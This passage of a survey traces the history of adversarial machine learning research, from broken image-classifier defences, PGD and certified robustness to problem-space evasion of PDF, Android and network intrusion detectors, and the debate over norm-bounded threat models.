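| Input transformations (five ways of processing the picture) | ImageNet | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers of thermometer encoding had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

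In the original evaluation, a white-box attack left the combined defence at 80% accuracy, but a black-box attack, using altered pictures made for a different network, reduced it to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a correct white-box attack should never do worse. If it does, the attack is failing, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy of two defences, both of which used adversarial training. The stronger, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 steps.

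The result of seven out of nine needs some qualification. One of the seven was proposed as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Against another, Defense-GAN, the new attack succeeded only 45% of the time. For a third, Stochastic Activation Pruning, dblp lists a 2020 erratum about the attack, written by Carlini and one of the defence's designers, so the 0% accuracy reported in 2018 is less certain than the other figures. Even so, most of the defences that ICLR had accepted failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

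In a USENIX talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) estimated that most of the defence papers spent about half their length on evaluation. The trouble was that the designers were used to ordinary machine learning, where the test images are fixed before anyone trains the model and a better score is a better result. To test a defence, an attacker makes new images aimed at that particular model, so a high score may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak.

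Athalye and colleagues recommended that a defence's designers state a realistic threat model, make testable claims, and attack their own defence with methods built to defeat it. Security researchers already had these habits. ICML published the paper that summer, which brought the recommendations to machine learning researchers. Carlini has won best paper awards at both ICML and the IEEE symposium.

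Security conferences had been no better at judging defences, however. Carlini's *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* listed accepted defences that were later broken, from the IEEE symposium in 2016 and CCS in 2017 as well as ICLR in 2017 and 2018.

### Why machine learning conferences took up the subject

Researchers could read each other's work quickly. ICLR puts submissions and reviews on OpenReview, a public website, and Athalye and colleagues posted their attacks on arXiv in February 2018, before the conference met. Some of Carlini's attacks on defences, including defences from CVPR 2018, appear in dblp only as preprints. But security researchers posted preprints too, and Carlini and Wagner put their 2017 symposium paper on arXiv nine months before the symposium. Open publishing therefore explains the pace of the research better than it explains why so much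 of it went to machine learning conferences.

Shared datasets probably mattered more. Of the nine defences at ICLR, six used CIFAR-10, two used ImageNet and one used MNIST. Five of the six on CIFAR-10 limited changes to each pixel to 0.031, so anyone could compare them. Only four of the nine had released complete code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, but the others could be rebuilt from their descriptions, and Athalye's group published its own versions of all of them. By contrast, Evans's group had to open every altered PDF to check that it still did harm.

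The evidence that cheap graphics processors drew people in is weaker. Athalye and colleagues took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps to attack a picture, which one processor can do easily for small images. This helped students start working on images, but it doesn't explain why they didn't start with spam, since the earlier attacks on spam filters needed even less computing. Defences were also still hard to test at larger scales. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult to carry out on ImageNet.

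The size of the machine learning community is the best-supported cause. NeurIPS now accepts about 17 times as many papers as NDSS, so machine learning conferences would publish most of the work even if they were no more interested in it than security conferences. In Zhang's figures, AI venues have only a little more than twice as many citations as security venues, although they include several very large conferences. Citations are a rough guide, but they suggest that security conferences gave the subject a bigger share of their programmes.

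Machine learning researchers also had reasons to study adversarial examples that did not depend on an attacker. Carlini's two reasons to care about them were to make machine learning robust and to make it better. Szegedy and colleagues had been trying to understand what networks learn, and theorists also took up the subject. By Evans's count, 15% of the papers on adversarial examples from 2018 and 2019 contain both "theorem" and "proof". Such work suits a machine learning conference better than a security one, because a theorem about networks can be interesting even if the attacker is unrealistic.

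### Growth at the security conferences

Security conferences published more on adversarial machine learning after 2014, and much of the new work was about deep networks. In 2016 CCS published an attack on face recognition, and in 2017 it published MagNet, a defence for image classifiers that Carlini and Wagner then broke. In 2018 Evans's group, which had worked on PDF malware, presented a defence for image classifiers at NDSS, according to the UVA Security Research Group's site.

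The NDSS defence, feature squeezing, compares the network's answer for a picture with its answer for a simplified copy. One way to simplify a picture is to use fewer shades. In black and white, for example, pixels of 0.1 and 0.35 both become 0. Simplifying often removes a small alteration, and the two answers then disagree. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, the method caught 98.2% of altered images of handwritten digits and 85% of those from ImageNet. It wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of ordinary digits. The group was working on a problem that deep learning researchers had set, even though Evans criticised their definition of an adversarial example that same year.

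A later review of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the leading security conferences found that 78 considered only deep learning. This suggests that the standard problem shifted to deep learning even among researchers who still published at security conferences. Those conferences have since published work on attacks against language models too, and researchers from both communities can also publish at IEEE SaTML, whose first proceedings date from 2023.

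Work on the older targets continued. NDSS published a study of evasive PDF malware in 2016, and CCS published another in 2017 in which the attacker saw only whether the detector accepted or blocked a file. Of the ten August 2026 papers that Waseda University's classifier scored highest, one is about malware detectors and one is about network intrusion detection.

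## How a worst-case bound replaced the attacker's cost, 2015–2019

The stronger of the two ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues failed to weaken came from a group at MIT. The group's paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), also gave deep learning researchers their standard statement of the problem. The attacker chooses the most damaging change from a fixed set, and the designer tries to keep the model's loss low even then. This statement leaves out the price of each change and the value of a successful attack, which had determined the spammer's behaviour in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model.

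### The worst change in an allowed set

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Here L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a network with weights θ is about picture x, whose true label is y. Mądry and colleagues added an attacker to the formula. For each picture, the attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S and chooses the one that raises the loss most. The designer's problem becomes

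minimise over θ: average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

In the experiments, S contained every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 5 on their worst altered versions, while network B has average losses of 0.4 and 1. Ordinary training favours A, but the new objective favours B.

Mądry and colleagues traced problems of this form back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. Two other groups had already applied the idea to adversarial examples, but with single-step attacks. The formula changes the game that Dalvi and colleagues had described. Their spammer had gains and costs separate from the filter designer's, so an attack could hurt the designer and still lose the spammer money. In the min-max version, the attacker gains whatever the designer loses, so the attacker always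 attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can find the worst δ exactly for a large network in reasonable time. The fast gradient sign method approximates it by moving every pixel to the limit in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_next = clip(x_now + α × sign(gradient of L at x_now))

The step size is α, and "clip" moves any pixel beyond the limit back to it. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF detectors had the same two parts.

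A hypothetical two-pixel image shows why taking several steps helps. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels as fractions of the limit, so each lies between −1 and 1, and suppose the loss rises by 2a + b − 3ab. At the start, raising either pixel raises the loss, so the one-step attack sets both a and b to 1 and gains 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. PGD with steps of half the limit reaches a gain of 4 after four steps.

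| Step | a | b | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

After the first step, a is high enough that raising b further would lower the loss, so the attack starts lowering b. It then reaches the worst change the limit allows. But if it starts at a = −0.8 and b = 0.8, it ends at a = −1 and b = 1, where the loss has risen by only 2 and no small allowed step raises it further.

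Attackers therefore run PGD from random starting points, often several times. To see how much the starting point matters in real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find a change with a much higher loss than PGD does. They compared this with cryptography, where designers assume an attacker has limited computing power, and acknowledged that isolated changes with much higher loss might still exist.

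### Adversarial training with a stronger attack

In each round of adversarial training, the program runs PGD from a random start on each image in a batch, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

Changing the weights can also change which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and the program has found the true worst δ, it may still treat δ as fixed while it adjusts the weights. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but in the experiments the loss on altered pictures fell steadily.

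The success of adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the attack used, and also depends on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks learned to resist those attacks but not PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered pictures well.

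The table shows the accuracy of the final networks. The MNIST attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 attacker by up to 8 of 255 steps.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Most successful black-box attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, about eight percentage points more than with it. Mądry and colleagues called the adversarially trained network's robustness "still far from satisfactory". On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that includes the same CIFAR-10 test, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 model at 70.69% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that model fifth, so the best score in mid-2026 was higher.

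### What a certificate guarantees

When PGD finds no damaging change, a stronger attack might still find one. A certified defence proves, for a particular picture, that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017; published at ICML in 2018) showed how to train networks with several layers so that they could be certified on most pictures. Wong and Kolter argued that attackers were winning the contest with designers, and that a single mistake could be extremely harmful.

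Most deep networks are built from units that receive a total t and output t if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the allowed changes to a picture can move t anywhere between −1 and 1. Tracking the possible outputs of one unit is easy, but thousands of units have too many combinations to track. Wong and Kolter instead let the output take any value that is at least 0, at least t, and at most (t + 1)/2. These values form a triangle that contains every real output and some impossible ones. The search for the worst case then becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

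The impossible outputs make the result cautious. Suppose two units receive the same t, and the right class leads a wrong one by

c − first output + 2 × second output

In the real network the two outputs are always equal, so the lead never falls below c. With the triangles, when t is 0 the first output can be 0.5 while the second is 0, so the lead can fall to c − 0.5. If c is 1, the lead stays positive and the picture gets a certificate. If c is 0.3, the calculation gives −0.2 and the picture gets no certificate, even though no attack on it exists.

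Solving a linear program for every picture and every wrong class would still take too long. Wong and Kolter found that one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a guaranteed bound on each program's optimal value, and they trained the original network to improve that bound.

On MNIST, with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, an ordinary network misclassified 1.07% of unaltered digits and 81.68% under PGD. The certified network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits and 4.11% under PGD, and its certificates guaranteed that no attack within the limit could push the error above 5.82%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of the same size, certified training raised the error on unaltered pictures more, from 9.36% to 21.73%. Training took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as usual, which made the method infeasible for ImageNet.

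Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates on ImageNet by another route. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has an ordinary network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed the idea and proved a weaker guarantee. If the network gives the winning answer for a share p of the noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 size below

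R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof works because changing the picture by δ shifts all the noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues found that the network that would lose the most votes from such a shift divides the two classes with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that network, a change of size 0.5 leaves the winning answer with 61% of the votes. A change of 0.7 would leave it with 45%, and the result would flip. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The program can only estimate p by sampling noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a very high probability, which the designer chooses.

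On ImageNet, 49% of pictures were correctly classified with a certificate at an L2 radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. An L2 size of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 of a picture's values by 8 steps each. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8 steps gives an L2 size of about 12. The guarantees therefore cover a much smaller set of changes than an L-infinity limit of 8 steps would allow.

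Wong and Kolter acknowledged that their guarantee covers only changes within a small L-infinity limit. They pointed out that researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses and image classifiers with simple rotations, and that neither change stays within such a limit.

### A norm bound as a cost model

A norm bound amounts to a cost function that is zero for changes within the limit and infinite for larger ones. If Dalvi and colleagues' formula uses this cost, the spammer attacks whenever a change within the limit gets the message past the filter, no matter how little the delivery is worth.

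In the 2004 spam example, an email scores 3 and the spammer must get it down to 0. Deleting "viagra" lowers the score by 2 at a cost of 5, deleting "refinance" lowers it by 1 at a cost of 2, and each added good word lowers it by 1 at a cost of 1. A test that only limits the number of changed words ignores these differences in cost.

With a limit of one change, the spammer's best move is to delete "viagra", which leaves a score of 1. The filter still blocks the email, so the researcher counts the filter as safe. But a spammer who values delivery at 4 can add three good words for 3 and get through. With a limit of two changes, the spammer can get through by deleting both spam words for 7, or by deleting "viagra" and adding one good word for 6. The researcher therefore counts the filter as broken, even though a spammer who values delivery at 4 would do neither.

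The researcher could raise the limit to three, which includes the attack the spammer would choose. But no limit distinguishes this filter from the better one in which each good word lowers the score by only a half.

| | Good words subtract 1 | Good words subtract 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of one change | Safe | Safe |
| Limit of two changes or more | Broken | Broken |
| Cheapest way past the filter | 3 | 6 |
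| Spammer who values delivery at 4 | Gets through | Gives up |

The two-change attack on the better filter deletes both spam words, which costs 7. Biggio and Roli's security evaluation curve, which shows the error rate at every limit, would be the same for both filters if the limit counted words.

One remedy is to limit the attacker's spending instead of the number of words. If the attacker can spend up to 4, the first filter fails and the second holds, which is the right answer for this spammer. Kireev and colleagues call this a cost-bounded objective. It keeps the form of the deep learning problem, so a designer can still use adversarial training.

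They also let the value of a successful attack vary. An attacker who gains g from an attack and wants a profit of at least τ will spend up to g − τ on it. With τ = 0, the attacker will spend up to $200 to disguise a fraudulent payment of $200, and up to $2,000 to disguise one of $2,000. A designer who protects every payment against an attacker with $500 gives up accuracy to stop unprofitable attacks on small payments, and leaves the $2,000 payment open to someone who spends $600. In their experiments, defences that treated all attacks as equally valuable could make a model less robust against attackers who cared about profit.

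An ordinary norm also treats raising a feature's value the same as lowering it by the same amount. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) assigns separate costs to increases and decreases, because lowering a feature can make an attack less useful, as when a malware author deletes objects from a PDF file.

The assumption that small changes take no effort is fairly accurate for digital images. Someone who uploads a file can alter a pixel by one step or by eight very easily. But altering it by 100 steps is just as easy, so the assumption that changes beyond the limit are impossible is doubtful. The limit makes sense only if the attacker loses something when a person notices the change.

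### Reasons to accept the bound

The bound is precise enough for researchers to test each other's claims, as Athalye and colleagues did with the ICLR defences. It also lets designers compare a new network with older ones on a leaderboard.

A small norm bound also removes the need for human judges. If a change is too small to turn a cat into a dog, the altered picture keeps its label, so a computer can score millions of altered pictures. The bound also defines the exact set of changes that a proof must cover. Wong and Kolter needed such a set to certify a network, and "any change that a spammer would find worthwhile" would have been too vague.

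The designer also doesn't need to guess what attackers want, whereas Dalvi and colleagues did. A network that withstands every change in a set withstands any attacker limited to those changes, whatever their motives.

The strongest security argument for the bound is that it sets a minimum requirement. An attacker who can put stickers on a picture can also make invisible changes to it, so a classifier that fails on invisible changes can't be secure against that attacker. This argument holds when the attacker can actually make the changes within the bound, as with a picture uploaded as a file. It fails for an email, where a small L-infinity change might mean 0.03 of a word, and for a malware detector when no working program could produce the changed input values. In these cases, a model could fail the test and still be hard to attack.

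### Evans's three problems

In his May 2018 keynote, Evans called the distance-based definition of an adversarial example the "Biggio" definition and listed three problems with it.

One objection, from Evans, is that every model with boundaries has adversarial examples. Any classifier that uses more than one label must switch between labels somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. The existence of such inputs therefore can't show that a model is bad. Worst-case robustness, however, measures the share of ordinary inputs that lie within the perturbation limit of a mistake, and Mądry and colleagues' results show that this share can differ greatly between models. Evans's objection is a good one against any promise to eliminate adversarial examples, but a weaker one against the benchmark.

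Evans considered the limit on the size of an attacker's changes very unnatural. In his group's own results, attackers who knew about its feature-squeezing detector succeeded on at most 6% of handwritten digits within the usual limit, but on up to 68% when they could make changes of any size. Which figure is relevant depends on whether a real attacker would respect the limit.

The last is that the definition counts all adversarial examples equally. The number of steps or queries an attack needs varies widely from picture to picture. The white-box attack on CIFAR-10 took 82 steps on average but only 3.6 for the 20 easiest pictures. The black-box attack needed about 60,000 queries on average but about 16,000 for the 20 easiest. An attacker who will settle for any 20 successes can look for easy pictures. With a simple rule for choosing them, the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 used 1.3 times as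 many queries as it would have with a perfect choice, compared with 3.9 times for a random choice. The average therefore overstates the work such an attacker has to do.

Evans also compared the field with cryptography and ordinary system security. He put the attacker's chance of success at about 2⁻¹²⁸ (roughly one in 3 × 10³⁸) in cryptography and 2⁻³² (about one in four billion) in system security. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network failed on 54% of pictures. Cryptographers also require proofs, and threat models in system security cover the attacker's capabilities, motivations and rationality. For adversarial machine learning, Evans listed only "white-box, black-box", terms for what the attacker knows.

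The comparison is harsh, since the CIFAR-10 network also misclassified 13% of unaltered pictures, and encryption has no equivalent of an ambiguous input such as a blurry photograph. It also partly supports the norm bound, because cryptographers don't usually ask how much an attacker would gain from reading a message. They can ignore this because the attacker almost never succeeds. When an attack works on half of all inputs, it matters a great deal which half, and a measure that gives every input the same value doesn't capture that.

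Evans ended with a comparison from Ali Rahimi's prize speech at NIPS in December 2017. Rahimi had called machine learning alchemy, which he said was acceptable for photo-sharing but not for health care. Evans pointed out that alchemists had a testable goal, an established theory and careful laboratory methods. Although they were wrong, their work led to chemistry.

### The rules of the game

Two months later, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton published a more detailed critique, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They examined papers that proposed defences against small changes to inputs and justified those defences on security grounds. They identified a set of standard rules shared by more than fifty of these papers. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random picture, may change it by at most ε, and tries to cause an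 error. Goodfellow, who had helped to create the rules, was a co-author of the critique.

Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real attackers and sorted them by what they could submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to get past a copyright detector |
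| Anything that doesn't arouse suspicion | A disguise that beats face recognition while guards are watching |
| Anything that carries a particular content or payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no convincing case of an attacker who needs changes too small to notice, the setting closest to the field's standard rules. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, so an uploader can make visible changes to get past a copyright filter. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Malware authors don't start from a random malicious file and look for a small change in the features a detector measures.

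The norm is also a poor measure of how different two pictures look to people. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but usually produces a change that is large in every norm. Two pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can look very different from each other.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was still the best defence for that dataset, to show how little protection the standard rules might give. They changed only background pixels away from the strokes of each digit, so a person could still read it. The network got none of these digits right. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, and the median number of attempts before the network made a mistake was six.

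Neither attack is subtle, and Mądry and colleagues had never claimed to resist changes of that size. They had called better measures of similarity an important direction for research. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem whose solution would, they hoped, carry over to other problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions were trained directly on the toy problem and did not seem to carry over. There was some transfer, since Mądry and colleagues had found that their MNIST network also resisted fairly large L2 changes, but Sharma and Chen had later found small changes, measured in other norms, that defeated it.

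Gilmer and colleagues also described an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the network misclassifies one. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures, compared with 4.8% for the same network after ordinary training. The attacker would therefore need about 8 attempts on average against the defended network and about 21 against the undefended one. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models were still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design.

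Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and argued in the paper that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. The errors that the fast gradient sign method finds make up a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, but an attacker can reach them almost every time. He wanted designers to estimate how often an attacker would be present and choose the model accordingly.

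Suppose a share q of the CIFAR-10 pictures comes from an attacker who stays within the limit and always fools the ordinary network. The ordinary network is then right 95.2% × (1 − q) of the time, and the defended one 87.3% × (1 − q) + 45.8% × q. The defended network is better once q exceeds about 15%. In the example Goodfellow cited, which compared another defence with an undefended model under a 10-step attack, the threshold was 7.1%. A stronger attack would raise the threshold, and no threshold applies to an attacker who ignores the limit. Still, his calculation restores one thing the min-max objective had left out, the likelihood of an attack.

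Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there were good reasons to study the errors these changes caused, but wanted researchers to present the work as a contribution to machine learning unless they could name a real system and a believable attacker. Their example of good security work was a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley had designed to withstand deliberately misspelled words. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but spammers were misspelling words at the time.

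## What became of poisoning and of attacks that must work in practice, 2014–2026

Malware researchers couldn't adopt the limit on pixel changes that image researchers used. They could compute which changes to a detector's inputs would fool it, but they often had no way to build a working file with those inputs. Poisoning, the other main concern of the early field, lost ground because few newcomers took it up. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) wrote in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that recent work had focused primarily on evasion.

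### Numbers that no file can have

A malware detector judges a file by a list of numbers computed from it, such as its size and how many fonts it contains. Researchers call the set of all possible lists the feature space, and the set of real files, messages or programs the problem space. The difference hardly matters for an image classifier, because any list of 784 brightness values is a picture, but it matters a great deal for malware, because most lists match no file that could exist. A feature-space attack changes the numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the file, and the attacker has to accept whatever numbers result.

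A year after calling their own nonlinear detector almost impossible to evade, Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector built by others. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, presented at the IEEE symposium in 2014, describes their problem-space attack on PDFrate, an online service that scored uploaded PDF files. PDFrate ran 202 features of each file through 1,000 decision trees and reported the percentage of trees that classified the file as malicious.

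PDFrate's designers had publicly described 135 of its features. Šrndić and Laskov worked out how to set 35 of these to almost any value and increase 33 others by adding content that PDFrate counted and PDF readers ignored. They then used the 2013 gradient method to choose target values for the features, and built a file that matched them as closely as possible. The table shows part of the result for one malicious file.

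| Feature | Original file | Value the attack asked for | Altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The attackers ignored the negative file size that the attack called for, because no file can have one. The author's name has 11 characters because the attack also called for two lowercase letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters in that field. The gradient method treats the features as independent, but they depend on one another.

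The altered files fooled PDFrate anyway. The researchers tested 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%. An attacker who knew only the features brought the median score down to about 33%. One who also knew the training data and the learning algorithm brought it down only a little further, to 28%. The less informed attacker relied on a surrogate model that had learned from different files and classified only 61% of PDFrate's own training files correctly. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files still carried out their exploits.

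Feature-space tests can also make a detector look weaker than it is. Smutz and Stavrou, who designed PDFrate, simulated an attacker who gives the most important features values typical of harmless files, and the detector's accuracy collapsed. It also collapsed when Šrndić and Laskov changed ten feature values directly. But when they built actual files, the attack had little effect, because they could control only five of the ten features and every change altered other features.

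Smutz and Stavrou's defence added simulated attacks to the training data. It worked against the attack they had simulated, but accuracy fell below 10% when Šrndić and Laskov copied the features of harmless files instead. Training on these new attacks restored it. Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 spam filter had a similar limitation because it predicted one particular disguise for each email.

PDFrate was an easy target because its designers had published most of its features, did not retrain it regularly, and showed users the exact score. Šrndić and Laskov chose it partly for these reasons and warned that their results might differ for other systems.

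### Five hundred working files

Xu, Qi and Evans argued in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (NDSS 2016) that earlier studies had underestimated attackers by assuming they could only add content to a malicious file. They also pointed out that Biggio's group had never built the evasive PDFs its 2013 attack described. Their own method needed only the detector's score for each file, with no gradient or knowledge of the model.

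The method imitates evolution. A program makes 48 copies of a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces some of the objects in each, taking new objects from harmless files. It runs every copy on a virtual machine and checks whether the copy still tries to contact the same internet addresses. If it does, its fitness is

0.5 − detector's score

and if it doesn't, it gets the lowest possible fitness. The program discards the broken copies, changes the rest again, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. A copy with positive fitness both works and gets past a detector that blocks files scoring 0.5 or more.

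Xu and colleagues tested Hidost, Šrndić and Laskov's own detector from 2013, and the copy of PDFrate that the pair had built for their study. The program found a working evasive version of each of the 500 malicious files for both detectors. On one desktop computer, this took about six days for PDFrate (16 minutes per file) and two days for Hidost (5 minutes per file), although Hidost's designers had meant it to resist evasion. Of the 2,859 evasive files for Hidost, 761 were made only by adding content, which was all the 2013 attackers could do.

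The 500 files were what remained of 10,980 after several rounds of selection. Most of the others dropped out because they did nothing visible in the researchers' test environment, which is little evidence of how easy they would be to disguise. The last round began with 1,384 working files. Before any attack, PDFrate caught 1,378 of them, but Hidost caught only 502. The researchers had taken each file apart and reassembled it, which may have changed the structure that Hidost examines. If so, reassembly, which was not designed as an attack, got most of the files past a detector with a laboratory accuracy above 99.9%.

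Xu and colleagues blamed the features the detectors used. PDF malware in the training data rarely contained fonts, because its writers had no reason to include text, so PDFrate learned to treat files without fonts as suspicious. In one example, adding some ordinary pages raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and, along with other changes, lowered the file's score from 0.998 to 0.43. The exploit did not depend on any of the features that changed. Xu and colleagues doubted that any feature in either detector could resist an attacker, and recommended features based on what a file does.

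Hiding the score would have stopped this program, because the score guides its search. But *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), which appeared at CCS, describes a method that doesn't need the score. The method counts how many random changes it takes for the detector to accept a file and how many for the file to stop working, then uses these two counts to choose the most promising files. Evans showed in his 2018 talk that the original program still found files that evaded the detector when its threshold was lowered to 0.25.

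These experiments came closer to measuring an attacker's effort than the early work on spam, which had used invented prices. An operator can compare sixteen minutes of computing with the value of an attack, although that figure leaves out the expert work of building the tool. Attackers can also reuse files made for one detector against another. The files that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but files made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two.

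### Training on numbers, testing on files

Adversarial training takes far less computation if the program can alter the numbers that describe a file instead of building and running a file at each step. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether this shortcut protects against attacks that use real files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, which they presented at USENIX Security. They trained PDF detectors against feature-space attacks that keep the change small, then tested the detectors against methods that produce working malware, including the program by Xu and colleagues.

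The shortcut had limited success with detectors that look at a file's structure, such as Hidost, but worked well with those that look more at content, such as PDFrate. Tong and colleagues improved both kinds by identifying "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change without breaking the malware, and holding them fixed during training.

A simple case shows why this should help. Suppose a file looks malicious because it contains the object that launches its exploit and lacks fonts and metadata. A real attacker can add fonts and metadata but has to keep the launching object. A feature-space attacker allowed to change one feature will probably remove the launching object, since it is the strongest sign of malware. Training against that attacker teaches the detector to rely less on the one sign a real attacker can't remove.

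Tong and colleagues also found that detectors trained on feature-space attacks withstood a variety of real attacks, while detectors trained on one real attack did less well against others. This is a point in favour of the deep learning approach, because a mathematical set of changes can be unrealistic and still cover more real attacks than any single realistic example, provided that it leaves fixed what the attacker can't change.

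Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) set out such limits in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, presented at the IEEE symposium. Their title echoes that of Szegedy and colleagues. They asked researchers to state four things about an attack: which changes the attacker can make to the object, what the altered object must still do, whether the changes would survive cleaning by the defender, and whether the object would look plausible to a person. A real attack then gives the detector

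x + δ + η

where x is the original list of features, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is whatever else changed along the way. They called the entries of η side-effect features. For the author's name in the PDF above, x and δ are both 0 and η is 11.

They also proved that a problem-space attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack on the same object could. A detector that withstands every possible change to its input features is therefore also safe against real files, but one that is safe against real files may still be vulnerable in feature space. The guarantee covers only the feature changes in the tested set, so a detector that withstands small changes may still fail against a working file whose features have changed a lot.

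To test the framework, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors. Their program transplanted pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, taking side effects into account when choosing the pieces. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and the attack evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version that prevents a few features from dominating the score. The program made thousands of evasive apps, taking a few minutes for each on average, much like the PDF experiment four years earlier.

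### Network traffic

A network intrusion detector summarises each connection in features such as its duration and the length of its longest packet. An attacker can change these features only by changing the traffic. Sending a longer packet, for instance, also raises the total amount of data, and the attack must still do its damage.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed attacks published since 2022 to see whether they had become more realistic. They mapped the steps an attacker would have to complete, and found many of them doubtful. Outsiders normally can't see an intrusion detector's scores or even its decisions, so they can't use any method that learns from the detector's answers, as the PDF attacks did. The most practical option left is to train a surrogate on similar traffic and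 hope that the attack carries over. The two researchers, who work at Carleton University in Canada, also found that regular retraining on recent traffic can weaken gradient-based attacks even if the training data contains no altered examples.

Frequent retraining also worked for Lowd and Meek's spam filters in 2005. Here it probably helps because an attacker's copy of the model goes out of date. But it also gives attackers a chance to poison the model, as Xu and colleagues note for malware detectors.

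*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), also from the Carleton researchers, tested about 2,200 combinations of network designs, feature sets and attacks. All the attacks came from image research, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The attacks changed the model's input values directly and assumed full knowledge of the model, which elShehaby and Matrawy themselves called highly unrealistic for a deployed detector.

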